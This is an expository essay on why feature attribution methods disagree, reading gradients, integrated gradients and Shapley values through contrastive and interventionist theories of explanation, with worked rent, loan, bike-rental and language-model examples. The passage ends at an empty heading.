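# Contrastive and interventionist theories of explanation and the disagreement of feature attributions

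## Feature attributions and the theories of explanation applied to them

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input, or feature, of a machine learning model contributed to the model's output in one case. A model that estimates the rent of a flat might use floor area and distance from the city centre as features, and an attribution for one flat gives each a number. Data scientists use these numbers to check models that are too complicated to read directly, and to explain single decisions to managers and customers.

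Feature attribution methods often give different scores for the same output of the same model. One view is that this is a fault, because at most one set of scores can be right. Another is that the scores are answers to different questions and can all be correct. The second view has a background in the philosophy of science, where some philosophers take an explanation to be an answer to a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" and others take it to show how an outcome would have changed under an intervention. On either theory, two different explanations of one fact can both be true. Whether the same holds for feature attributions depends on how the methods work.

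### Four methods and the place of the reference

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output. The simplest method takes the gradient, the slope of the output along each feature:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ moves slightly away from its present value. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by that value:

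$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Integrated gradients needs another input, $x'$, with which to compare the first. This is the reference, which much of the literature calls a baseline. The method averages the slope along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature covers on the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

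The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Start from the reference, switch the features one at a time to their values in $x$, and note how much the output moves when the turn of feature $i$ comes. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders in which one can switch the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

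Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their values from $x$ and the rest come from the reference. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The reference can also be a distribution of inputs, in which case $v(S)$ is an average output. Conditional Shapley values condition this average on the values of the features in $S$, while interventional Shapley values do not.

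Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single reference satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output and the reference output. The plain gradient lacks this property.

A linear model with two features is enough to show what the reference does. Let the monthly rent in euros be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 500 + 10x_1 - 40x_2$$

with $x_1$ the floor area in square metres and $x_2$ the distance from the centre in kilometres. A flat of 60 square metres, 5 kilometres out, gets 500 + 600 − 200 = 900 euros. On a linear model the slope is the same everywhere and the order of switching makes no difference, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value coincide. Both reduce to the feature's coefficient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. The table gives the scores for this one flat, first without a reference and then with two others: a suburban flat of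 80 square metres at 10 kilometres, for which the model also gives 900 euros, and a central flat of 40 square metres at 2 kilometres, for which it gives 820.

| Method and reference | Floor area | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +10 per m² | −40 per km | none (different units) |
| Gradient times input | +600 | −200 | +400 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, suburban flat | −200 | +200 | 0 |
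| Integrated gradients or Shapley, central flat | +200 | −120 | +80 |
| The same, both flats with equal weight | 0 | +40 | +40 |

For the same model and flat, floor area can have a positive, negative or zero score, all correctly calculated. The flat is smaller than the suburban flat, which lowers its rent by 200 euros, but larger than the central flat, which raises its rent by the same amount. The ranking of features by slope also depends on the units. Distance has the steeper slope when measured in kilometres, but in metres its slope would be −0.04 and floor area would rank first. On a linear model, gradient times input is the same calculation as integrated gradients with a reference of zero, even though it appears not to use a reference. Here, that reference is a flat with no floor area at the exact centre of the city, which a tenant is unlikely to want as a comparison.

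### How far the methods disagreed in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of disagreement among feature attributions. It began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they looked for disagreement in the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another, and regarded that as a clear case of disagreement.

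Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two attributions have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that have the same rank, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how two attributions order a set of features that the user picks. In the rent example, the attributions for the suburban and central references have a feature agreement of 1 and a sign agreement of 0 at $k = 2$.

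Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, they included SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many variations of the input and reports its coefficients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant. For a news text classifier, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. These figures come from older models,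 including random forests, a small recurrent network for text and the image network ResNet-18, and do not measure disagreement on current systems.

In the COMPAS results, the pattern of agreement is more telling than the averages. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the members of one pair disagreed strongly with those of the other. This is expected from the formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply a slope by a displacement, which gives scores in units of the output. At least some of the disagreement is therefore between methods that measure different kinds of quantity, as the forgiving view would predict.

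Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that complex models may make it harder for each method to find the true explanation, so that the methods produce different false ones. They observed that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression. Their suggestion assumes that there is one true explanation. When methods disagreed, practitioners in their online study either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do in 86% of responses.

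### What a why-question consists of

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, proposed the most explicit theory of how one fact can have several explanations. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and one must know which question somebody has asked before one can judge the answer. Earlier philosophers had mostly treated an explanation as an argument that derives the fact from laws and circumstances.

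A why-question is a triple $(P_k, X, R)$. The topic $P_k$ is the fact to be explained. The contrast class $X = \{P_1, \dots, P_k, \dots\}$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation $R$ is the kind of connection that something must have to the topic and the contrast class to count as an answer.

*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) lists three contrastive readings of van Fraassen's question of why Adam ate the apple: why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, and why he, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question, but it doesn't explain why he chose the apple over another fruit. Van Fraassen's answer to that second question is that Eve offered him an apple.

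The relevance relation can also vary. If asked why blood circulates through the body, one person might say that the heart pumps it and another that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Only the first reply helps someone who wants to know what drives the blood. The contrast class and the relevance relation can also change together. For example, a person might ask what circumstances led Adam to the apple rather than the pear, or what motives led him to eat it rather than refuse it.

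A direct answer to such a question is true when the topic is true, the other members of the contrast class are false, and the reason cited is true. The word "because" adds only that the reason bears the relation $R$ to the topic and its alternatives. A why-question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. If people's shared background knowledge contradicts one of these presuppositions, the question does not arise for them. For example, the question of why Peter rather than Paul has a disease does not arise for people who know that both have it.

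The parts of a why-question carry over to attributions fairly well. The topic is that the model gave 900 euros for this flat. The reference supplies a contrast, and the formula supplies something like a relevance relation, since it determines whether a slope, a displacement or an average over orders counts. The presuppositions also carry over, and they can fail. The model gives the suburban flat 900 euros too, so there is no question of why this flat costs 900 euros and that one does not. The formula still returns −200 and +200. Those scores are a sensible answer to how two such different flats get the same rent, but they would confuse someone who believes they explain a difference in rent.

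Van Fraassen treats the quality of an answer separately from the meaning of the question. He judges an answer by how likely the reason it gives is to be true, how far that reason favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better or makes this one irrelevant. To judge how far a reason favours the topic, one must set aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise its probability is already 1. He could not say exactly which part of the background knowledge to keep, offered no formula for combining the criteria, and said he was less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest. The account is therefore much more precise about what a question asks than about what makes an answer bad.

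### Differences, causes and interventions

Theories that tie explanation to causes require more of the answer. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a fire caused by both a spark and oxygen, though normally only the spark explains it. His Difference Condition, which he had published in 1990, offers a reason. To explain why P rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Someone who asks why a room caught fire today but not yesterday is comparing two days when oxygen was present, and only today was there a spark. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out of a chamber full of sparks, an oxygen leak would explain the fire.

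A contrast can also make a fact easier to explain. Gijsbers discusses an example of Lipton's in which a man's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw a contemporary play rather than an older one on the same night, but not why he went out at all. Someone who asks why he chose that play rather than the older one takes it for granted that he went to the theatre, so the explanation doesn't have to account for that.

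Two of the four attribution formulas have the Difference Condition built into them when the reference is a single input. If the flat and the reference have the same floor area, then $x_1 - x'_1 = 0$ and integrated gradients gives the area a score of zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because switching the feature changes nothing. Gradient times input still gives the area a score of 600. By Lipton's standard, floor area is the wrong thing to cite when comparing two flats of equal size, even if the score accurately reflects the model's arithmetic. The condition separates candidate causes that mark a difference from those that do not, but it does not cover how much each one contributes. If two features both differ and affect the output only in combination, Lipton offers no rule for dividing the credit.

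James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the usual source for the view that explanations concern interventions. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) sets out the theory and applies it to machine learning. An intervention on a variable $X$ with respect to an outcome $Y$ is ideal if (1) it alone sets the value of $X$, (2) it cuts $X$ off from whatever normally determines it, (3) it affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$, and (4) it does not change the connection between $Y$ and those of its causes that are not on a path from $X$. In the familiar example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but forcing the needle down with a finger does not bring a storm, so the reading does not cause the weather.

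A generalisation $Y = G(X)$ is invariant if it holds under at least one intervention that moves $X$ from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and so changes the outcome from $G(x_0)$ to a different value $G(x_1)$. Woodward holds that a generalisation describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant. An explanation then consists of the generalisation and the actual value of $X$. Both must be at least approximately true, and together they must yield the actual outcome. The generalisation must also correctly give a different outcome for some other value of $X$ that an intervention could have produced. Explanations are meant to answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if some variable had taken another value.

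Interventionist theory is easy to apply to a trained model, because anyone who can run the model can intervene on its inputs. Changing the floor area from 60 to 80 while keeping the distance at 5 kilometres raises the predicted rent from 900 to 1,100 euros. The gradient predicts this increase exactly (20 × 10 = 200), but only because the model is linear. The same intervention may not be possible in the real world. Following work by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues on advice to people whom a model has turned down, White and d'Avila Garcez warn that when a person changes one feature of their situation, others that depend on it may change as well. A what-if question about a model's input can therefore have a different true answer from the same question about the person or flat the input describes.

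White and d'Avila Garcez also argue that a single what-if answer explains little. Suppose a bank's model refuses a man who earns 32,000 dollars but would have accepted him at 35,000. This does not show whether the model's output rises steadily with salary or jumps at exactly 35,000, or whether 34,000 and a further degree would have been enough. Answering those questions requires an equation, which their method, CLEAR, fits to the model's behaviour near the case in question and then tests. In one of their examples, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars. The fitted equation predicts that changing the person's status to married would raise this to 0.61. The network returns 0.57, and CLEAR reports the gap of 0.04 as an error. None of the other theories defines a wrong answer as definitely, because here a what-if claim about a model can be tested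 and its error measured.

### "Rather than" and "but"

So far, "contrast" has meant two different things. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. White and d'Avila Garcez report that, in his view, perhaps his most important finding was that explanations are contrastive. Miller calls the outcome Q in "why P rather than Q?" the foil. He later restated contrastive explanation in terms of structural models, which are systems of equations that calculate each variable's value from the values of others. In that work, he distinguishes two kinds of question.

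Suppose a model labels a photograph "wolf". One can ask why it gave the label "wolf" rather than "husky". Only one of these outcomes occurred, so answering the question requires working out what in the picture would have had to be different for the model to label it "husky". One can also ask why the model labelled this photograph "wolf" but another one "husky". Here both outcomes occurred, so the values on each side are already known, and one looks for the differences that account for the two labels. In both cases, Miller's answer is a pair made up of a variable's value on the side of the fact and its value on the side of the foil.

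Gijsbers makes nearly the same distinction and complains that many authors have missed it because English uses "rather than" for both kinds of contrast. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" (a late consequence of untreated syphilis) looks like the question about Adam and the pear. But Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, whereas the alternatives in a proper contrast class exclude one another. Gijsbers calls the Smith and Jones kind a contrast of parallels. His test is whether answering the question requires applying the same generalisation twice: Smith had untreated syphilis and so got paresis, and Jones did not have it and so did not. Van Fraassen includes both kinds under the contrast class, listing the question why this conductor warped rather than that one alongside the question why it warped rather than kept its shape.

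Choosing a reference for an attribution amounts to asking a "but" question, because the reference is another input. The completeness formula $f(x) - f(x')$ applies the model twice, as Gijsbers' test requires. The "rather than" foil depends on which output is being explained. One can attribute the score for "wolf", or the score for "wolf" minus the score for "husky", and the resulting lists may differ even with the same method and reference. A person who reports only the method and the reference therefore leaves out part of the question, namely which output was explained. Some references also make the "but" question odd, since nobody has met a case like an entirely black image or a flat of zero square metres.

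### Pluralism and contextualism

All of this supports explanatory pluralism, the view that one fact can have several correct explanations that do not reduce to one another. Contextualism about explanation goes further and holds that whether something explains at all depends on the context in which somebody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes the two by the role of people's interests. Using interests only to select what is to be explained is compatible with every traditional theory. For instance, someone may want to know why this conductor is bent now when it was straight before, or why it is bent while another is straight. The controversial claim is that interests still matter once the fact and its contrast are fully specified, and that the same reason may then explain the fact for one audience and not for another.

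Van Fraassen seems to have meant the stronger claim. In his story of a tower whose shadow reaches a terrace, the tower's height explains the shadow's length. But a maid says the owner chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace, and in that conversation the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen concluded that explanation is a relation between theory, fact and context (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*). Critics answer that the owner's wish for a long shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself, so causes explain effects in both conversations and only the fact under discussion has changed. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* make the general point that an apparent dependence on context may disappear once someone states the implicit contrast.

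The scores of −200 and +200 for floor area look like such a case. Once the first is labelled "compared with the suburban flat" and the second "compared with the central flat", neither statement depends on who is reading it. Defending both scores requires only pluralism. A contextualist about attributions would have to make the much stronger claim that, even with the model, output, reference and formula all stated, the score might explain the rent to the landlord but not to the tenant. That claim makes it harder to call any attribution mistaken.

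The pluralist has to be careful about the relevance relation. If every formula can have its own relation, then every formula counts as an answer to its own question. The pluralist then faces something close to Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's objection to van Fraassen, that his theory lets anything explain anything.

Two attributions conflict only if they answer the same question. Scores computed with different references can differ without contradiction, just as a village can be north of one town and south of another. But attributions seldom come with the question stated. It might be fixed by the formula, the reference, the purpose for which the reader wanted the scores, or what the reader reasonably takes a large positive number to mean, and these may not agree. Each concrete case therefore requires settling what fixes the question and what would make an answer to it false.

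## A rejected loan compared with different groups of applicants

Changing only the reference can change which features seem responsible for a loan rejection. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on loan applications from Lending Club, an American lending company, to predict from five features whether a borrower will default. They picked a high-income borrower whom the model scored at 0.28, too high for approval under a threshold that accepts 15% of applications. They then calculated interventional Shapley values for this score twice, first with all applicants as the reference and then with only accepted applicants. A positive value means the feature raised the predicted risk.

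| Reference | Average output | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In both rows, the average output and the five values add up to 0.27, which differs from 0.28 only because of rounding. The number of recently opened accounts has the largest value in both. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all have values of zero in the first row, but in the second they total 0.07, about a third of the sum of that row's five values. Merrick and Taly point out that someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that these three features had no bearing on the rejection. The difference is too large to be due to random sampling of the references, because the 95% confidence intervals are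 at most ±0.0007.

Of all the cases, this one favours the pluralist most. Both rows use the same model, applicant, output and formula, and differ only in the comparison group. Anyone who holds that at most one row can be right has to say which group is correct, and neither the model nor the mathematics determines that.

### An average of single comparisons

A simple result connects the two rows. Take $v(S)$ from the Shapley formula and write it as $v_r(S)$ when the reference is a single applicant $r$, and as $v_D(S)$ when the reference is a distribution $D$, so that $v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}[v_r(S)]$. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values average in the same way:

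$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[\phi_i(v_r)\big]$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between outputs, and the weights don't depend on the reference, so averaging the outputs first gives the same result as averaging the finished scores. This is why floor area's two separate scores cancelled to zero in the rent example when both flats served as the reference.

For the loan, the row for all applicants must therefore be a weighted average of the row for accepted applicants and a row for rejected ones, which Merrick and Taly do not print. Their appendix puts the accepted group at 20% of applicants rather than the 15% in the main text. At 20%, the average output among rejected applicants is about 0.16, and the debt-to-income ratio's attribution relative to them is about −0.01, although it could be zero given the rounding in the published figures. The ratio therefore counts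 against the borrower in a comparison with accepted applicants and, if anything, slightly in the borrower's favour in a comparison with rejected ones. The two effects nearly cancel in the comparison with all applicants, because that group contains four times as many rejected applicants as accepted ones.

In the appendix, Merrick and Taly also calculated the borrower's scores against individual reference applicants, then grouped the applicants that gave similar scores into five clusters. The debt-to-income ratio scores +0.04 against a cluster with 24% of the applicants, and −0.05 and −0.06 against two clusters that together hold 29%.

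Several published methods differ only in the distribution $D$. KernelSHAP draws whole references from the data. QII draws each absent feature separately from that feature's own distribution, and IME draws values uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. With uniform references, the same borrower's largest attribution is 0.07 for address, followed by 0.05 for credit score, while the attribution for recently opened accounts falls to 0.03. Conditional Shapley values don't fit this scheme, and in Merrick and Taly's example of a hiring model, they assign a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model ignores.

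An average can be correct but based on a comparison that nobody would ask about. Merrick and Taly also studied a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and explained its low score of about 0.06 for a person with a high level of education. With uniform references, capital gains get −0.79, which is almost the whole explanation. The person has no capital gains, but neither do over 90% of the people in the data. A value drawn uniformly from a range is practically never exactly zero, so the method compares this person with imaginary people who nearly all have capital gains and whose average score is 0.82. With the real data as the reference, capital gains get −0.03 and marital status comes first with −0.10. The −0.79 correctly explains why the person scores lower than the imaginary people, but this is of little use to someone who wants to know why education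 did not help more.

### The average output as a foil

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values add up to the difference between an output and the average output. Together, the scores can therefore explain why the model gave $f(x)$ rather than the foil, $E[f(x)]$. They object that there may be no possible input with that average output, so the "expected" value may be one that nobody who understood the situation would expect.

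Suppose a lender's model gives half of all applicants a default risk of 0.05 and the other half a risk of 0.45, so the average is 0.25. An applicant who scored 0.45 can sensibly ask why the score wasn't 0.05, but the model never gives a score of 0.25. On van Fraassen's theory, the question of why the score wasn't 0.25 still arises, because he requires only that the foil be false, and it is false that the applicant scored 0.25. On Miller's account of "rather than" questions, it has no good answer, because answering it would require finding a change to the application that would have produced 0.25, and there is no such change.

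Merrick and Taly's result suggests a reply to this objection, which Kumar and colleagues themselves describe. The same scores can be read as the average, over the references $r$, of the answers to "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?", where each $f(r)$ is the output for a particular input. Despite the wording, this is a "but" question, such as "Why did this applicant score 0.45 but that one 0.05?" Shapley values make more sense as the average answer to many such questions than as the answer to a single question about an average output. The objection therefore applies to the single-question interpretation, not to the scores themselves.

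The result also doesn't settle whether an average over all possible contrasts is a sensible summary. Kumar and colleagues question this because Miller found that people are selective about contrasts and find some more meaningful than others. Kumar and colleagues are discussing the average over subsets of features, but an average over references raises the same problem.

### What an average hides and what a sample gets wrong

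Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bike rentals shows how much an average over references can hide. For nine o'clock on an evening in May 2012, the model predicts 210 rentals, compared with an average of 151. With the whole dataset as the reference, temperature gets +47 and the hour of the day only +3, as if the time made hardly any difference to how many people hire a bike. Yet in over 60% of the single comparisons, the hour has the largest score of any feature, positive or negative. The clusters show how such large scores can average out to almost nothing:

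| Share of references | Average output | Score for hour | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |

Rentals at nine in the evening are high compared with the quietest times and low compared with the busiest. Temperature keeps its high average because its score has the same sign in every cluster. The hour's average of +3 is correct, but it doesn't show that the hour is unimportant. Merrick and Taly recommend checking how widely the individual scores vary before relying on their mean. They suggest clusters as one alternative, though they admit that their choice of five was arbitrary.

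Sampling can produce a different kind of mistake. Once somebody has settled on a reference distribution, each feature's score has a definite value, and an estimate can miss it. Merrick and Taly drew 100 references at random from the bike data and got −10 for the hour and +8 for whether it was a working day. They calculated 95% confidence intervals from the standard deviation $s$ of the scores against $N$ single references:

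$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 references, the interval for the hour runs from −36 to 15 and the one for the working day from −1 to 12. (The second interval is centered on 5.5 rather than 8, so it may come from another draw.) With the full test set, the intervals shrink to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. The estimate of −10 for the hour has the wrong sign and lies well outside the full test set's interval. By the formula, making an interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many references. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software gave a warning if users supplied more than 100.

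By Merrick and Taly's result, −10 is the exact score relative to those particular 100 hours, as a pluralist could point out. But the analyst used those hours only to represent the rest of the data. The number is an error because the analyst had already decided what to compare the evening with. Whether an attribution can be wrong therefore depends on whether someone has chosen the comparison, and on who chose it.

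### What US law requires of the comparison

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison group. Their procedure is to formulate a contrastive question, approximate the Shapley values for the references it specifies, and explain the results with a suitable summary. For instance, if grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay. A rejected loan applicant can seldom make that choice, because the lender calculates the reasons.

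In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation, with comments on how to state those reasons. According to the Federal Reserve's copy of this commentary, the rules apply to credit scoring systems as well as to human judgement.

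According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the comments require the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The comments don't require a particular method for selecting the reasons, but they give two examples that use different comparison groups. A lender may select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

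According to Shanklin and colleagues, two recent changes to the law did not affect the duty to give reasons or the comments on how to select them. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, on how the duty to give accurate reasons applies to complex algorithms. In April 2026 it removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results.

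A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference group's average. The two methods in the commentary therefore amount to calculating Shapley values with different reference groups. Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for payment history, 50 for income and 40 for time in the present job, for a total of 150, and needs 180 to pass. If applicants who narrowly pass average 65, 75 and 42 points on these factors, the applicant's largest shortfall is 25 points, for income. If all applicants average 78, 54 and 44, the largest shortfall is 18 points, for payment history. Two lenders could thus truthfully give different main reasons for rejecting the same applicant, depending on which group they used.

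The law therefore lets a lender compare an applicant with more than one group, including the whole pool of applicants, but the lender may not cite a factor missing from its scorecard. The applicant may still find it hard to tell which comparison the lender used, because the commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list income as a reason in the notice without saying whose income was higher.

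### One bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues then ask how far the purpose of these notices narrows the choice. They examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing them. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It calculates each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, a rescaled form of the probability, using a single approved profile as the reference. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

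Shanklin and colleagues make the assumptions of this procedure visible by rewriting it as a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a given input. On their account, any such test involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. This test resets various groups of the applicant's factors to their values in the approved profile and records how far the risk score falls. It then calculates the correlation between the size of the fall and the share of the notice's named factors that were in the group. With the right weights for the groups, this correlation ranks notices of a given length exactly as their average Shapley value does. The bank's procedure therefore picks the notice that does best on this test, which leaves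 open why anyone should prefer this test to another.

They find good reasons to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, which suggests a comparison with approved applicants. Notices are also meant to teach people where they fell short, and a comparison with someone who barely qualified does this better than one with someone who qualified easily. The commentary gives weaker support, because its first example uses applicants at or just above the passing score but its second uses all applicants.

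Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference of this kind, and they suggest, among other options, the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant. Their illustration, however, uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. With such a demanding reference, a notice might name a factor on which the applicant already does as well as people who narrowly pass.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the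 credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the records misstated the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve also has a problem. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice gives an argument against the Shapley ranking but no rule to replace it. In van Fraassen's terms, the legal setting does much to fix the contrast class but leaves part of the relevance relation undecided.

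### References that follow from the asker's aims

In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) proposes that the reference should depend on what the person asking wants to do with the explanation. He rejects both the view that there is one ideal explanation and the view that all explanations are equally valid. In his method, the person specifies which outcomes to compare with their own, which features to hold at given values, and how the other features may vary. The inputs that meet all three conditions, which he calls the relevant subspace, serve as the reference.

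The method is most convincing in the case of Ruth, an applicant in a German credit dataset. The model gives her a 0.73 probability of success, just below the threshold of 0.74. The average for all applicants is 0.70, so the usual Shapley values would explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was rejected. Kumar and colleagues make the same complaint more generally, that the average is often not the outcome people hope for.

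Watson therefore compares Ruth with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the duration of her loan has a score of −0.115 and the amount has a score of +0.061. The duration is about twice the group's average, and Ruth can ask for a shorter loan. The amount is also above average, and without the scores she might have reduced that instead. Her age has an even lower score, −0.168, but knowing that does not help her. The new reference is still a clear improvement, because the scores from the earlier one add up to a small positive number, which cannot explain why an application failed.

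Watson also requires the reference to be the one whose attribution leads the person to the action with the highest expected utility, a condition he calls rationality. Preferences alone can then change the scores. He imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical data and a high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert would rather not cut down on carbohydrates, and Ernie would rather not cut down on fat. Bert's attribution gives 94.9 to body mass index and 29.2 to blood pressure, while Ernie's gives them 42.6 and 66.9.

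Pluralism is enough to account for this apparent contextualism, because the patients' preferences affect only the choice of comparison group. Once Watson has stated the group, Bert's scores are as true for Ernie as for Bert, even if Ernie has less use for them.

The rationality requirement causes trouble when the results of the calculation influence the choice of reference. In one of Watson's examples, a model built to imitate the COMPAS algorithm places a 21-year-old Black defendant with a single previous offence in the highest risk group. The defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 if the algorithm is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. Watson compares high-risk defendants with people aged 33 or under who have at least one previous offence but a predicted risk in the lower half. The score for race differs more between Black and white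 defendants with this reference than with the whole dataset. Watson prefers the narrower reference because it makes bias more probable and so raises the expected reward from suing.

Suing has an expected value of 2 if the probability of bias is 50%, and 3.8 if it is 80%. By this reasoning, the defendant should always choose whichever comparison makes the algorithm look most biased. There are good reasons to compare the defendant with people of similar age and record, but the higher expected reward isn't one of them. Watson proves that only rational Shapley values satisfy both his requirement and the usual axioms. However, the proof assumes that if another group would serve the person better, they must have specified the relevant group incorrectly, so the result is true more or less by definition.

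Watson recognises the risk of confirmation bias and has three replies. First, if no data match what the person asks for, the method fails, and the person learns something from the failure. Second, if only a few cases match, the scores will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should reveal this. Third, if people must state their reference openly, others can challenge it. None of this stops someone from trying many large groups and reporting the most convenient one, let alone from making up references to fit an attribution. A stricter rule would be to choose the group before calculating any scores. Ruth could do that easily, since she knew from the start that she wanted to be compared with people who got their loans.

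## A language model's choice of one word rather than another

Merrick and Taly's borrower and Watson's Ruth were compared with other applicants. One can also keep the input fixed and compare the model's output with another output it could have given, which is Miller's "rather than" question. A language model raises this question at every word. It reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score $s_k$, the logit, for how well that token would come next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

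$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which accounts for the "-ing" but not for the choice of verb. When a foil is named, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains more generally that a foil is useful because so many tokens compete to come next, some equivalent in meaning, that a single list of scores mixes up grammatical and semantic influences.

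### Attributing the gap between two scores

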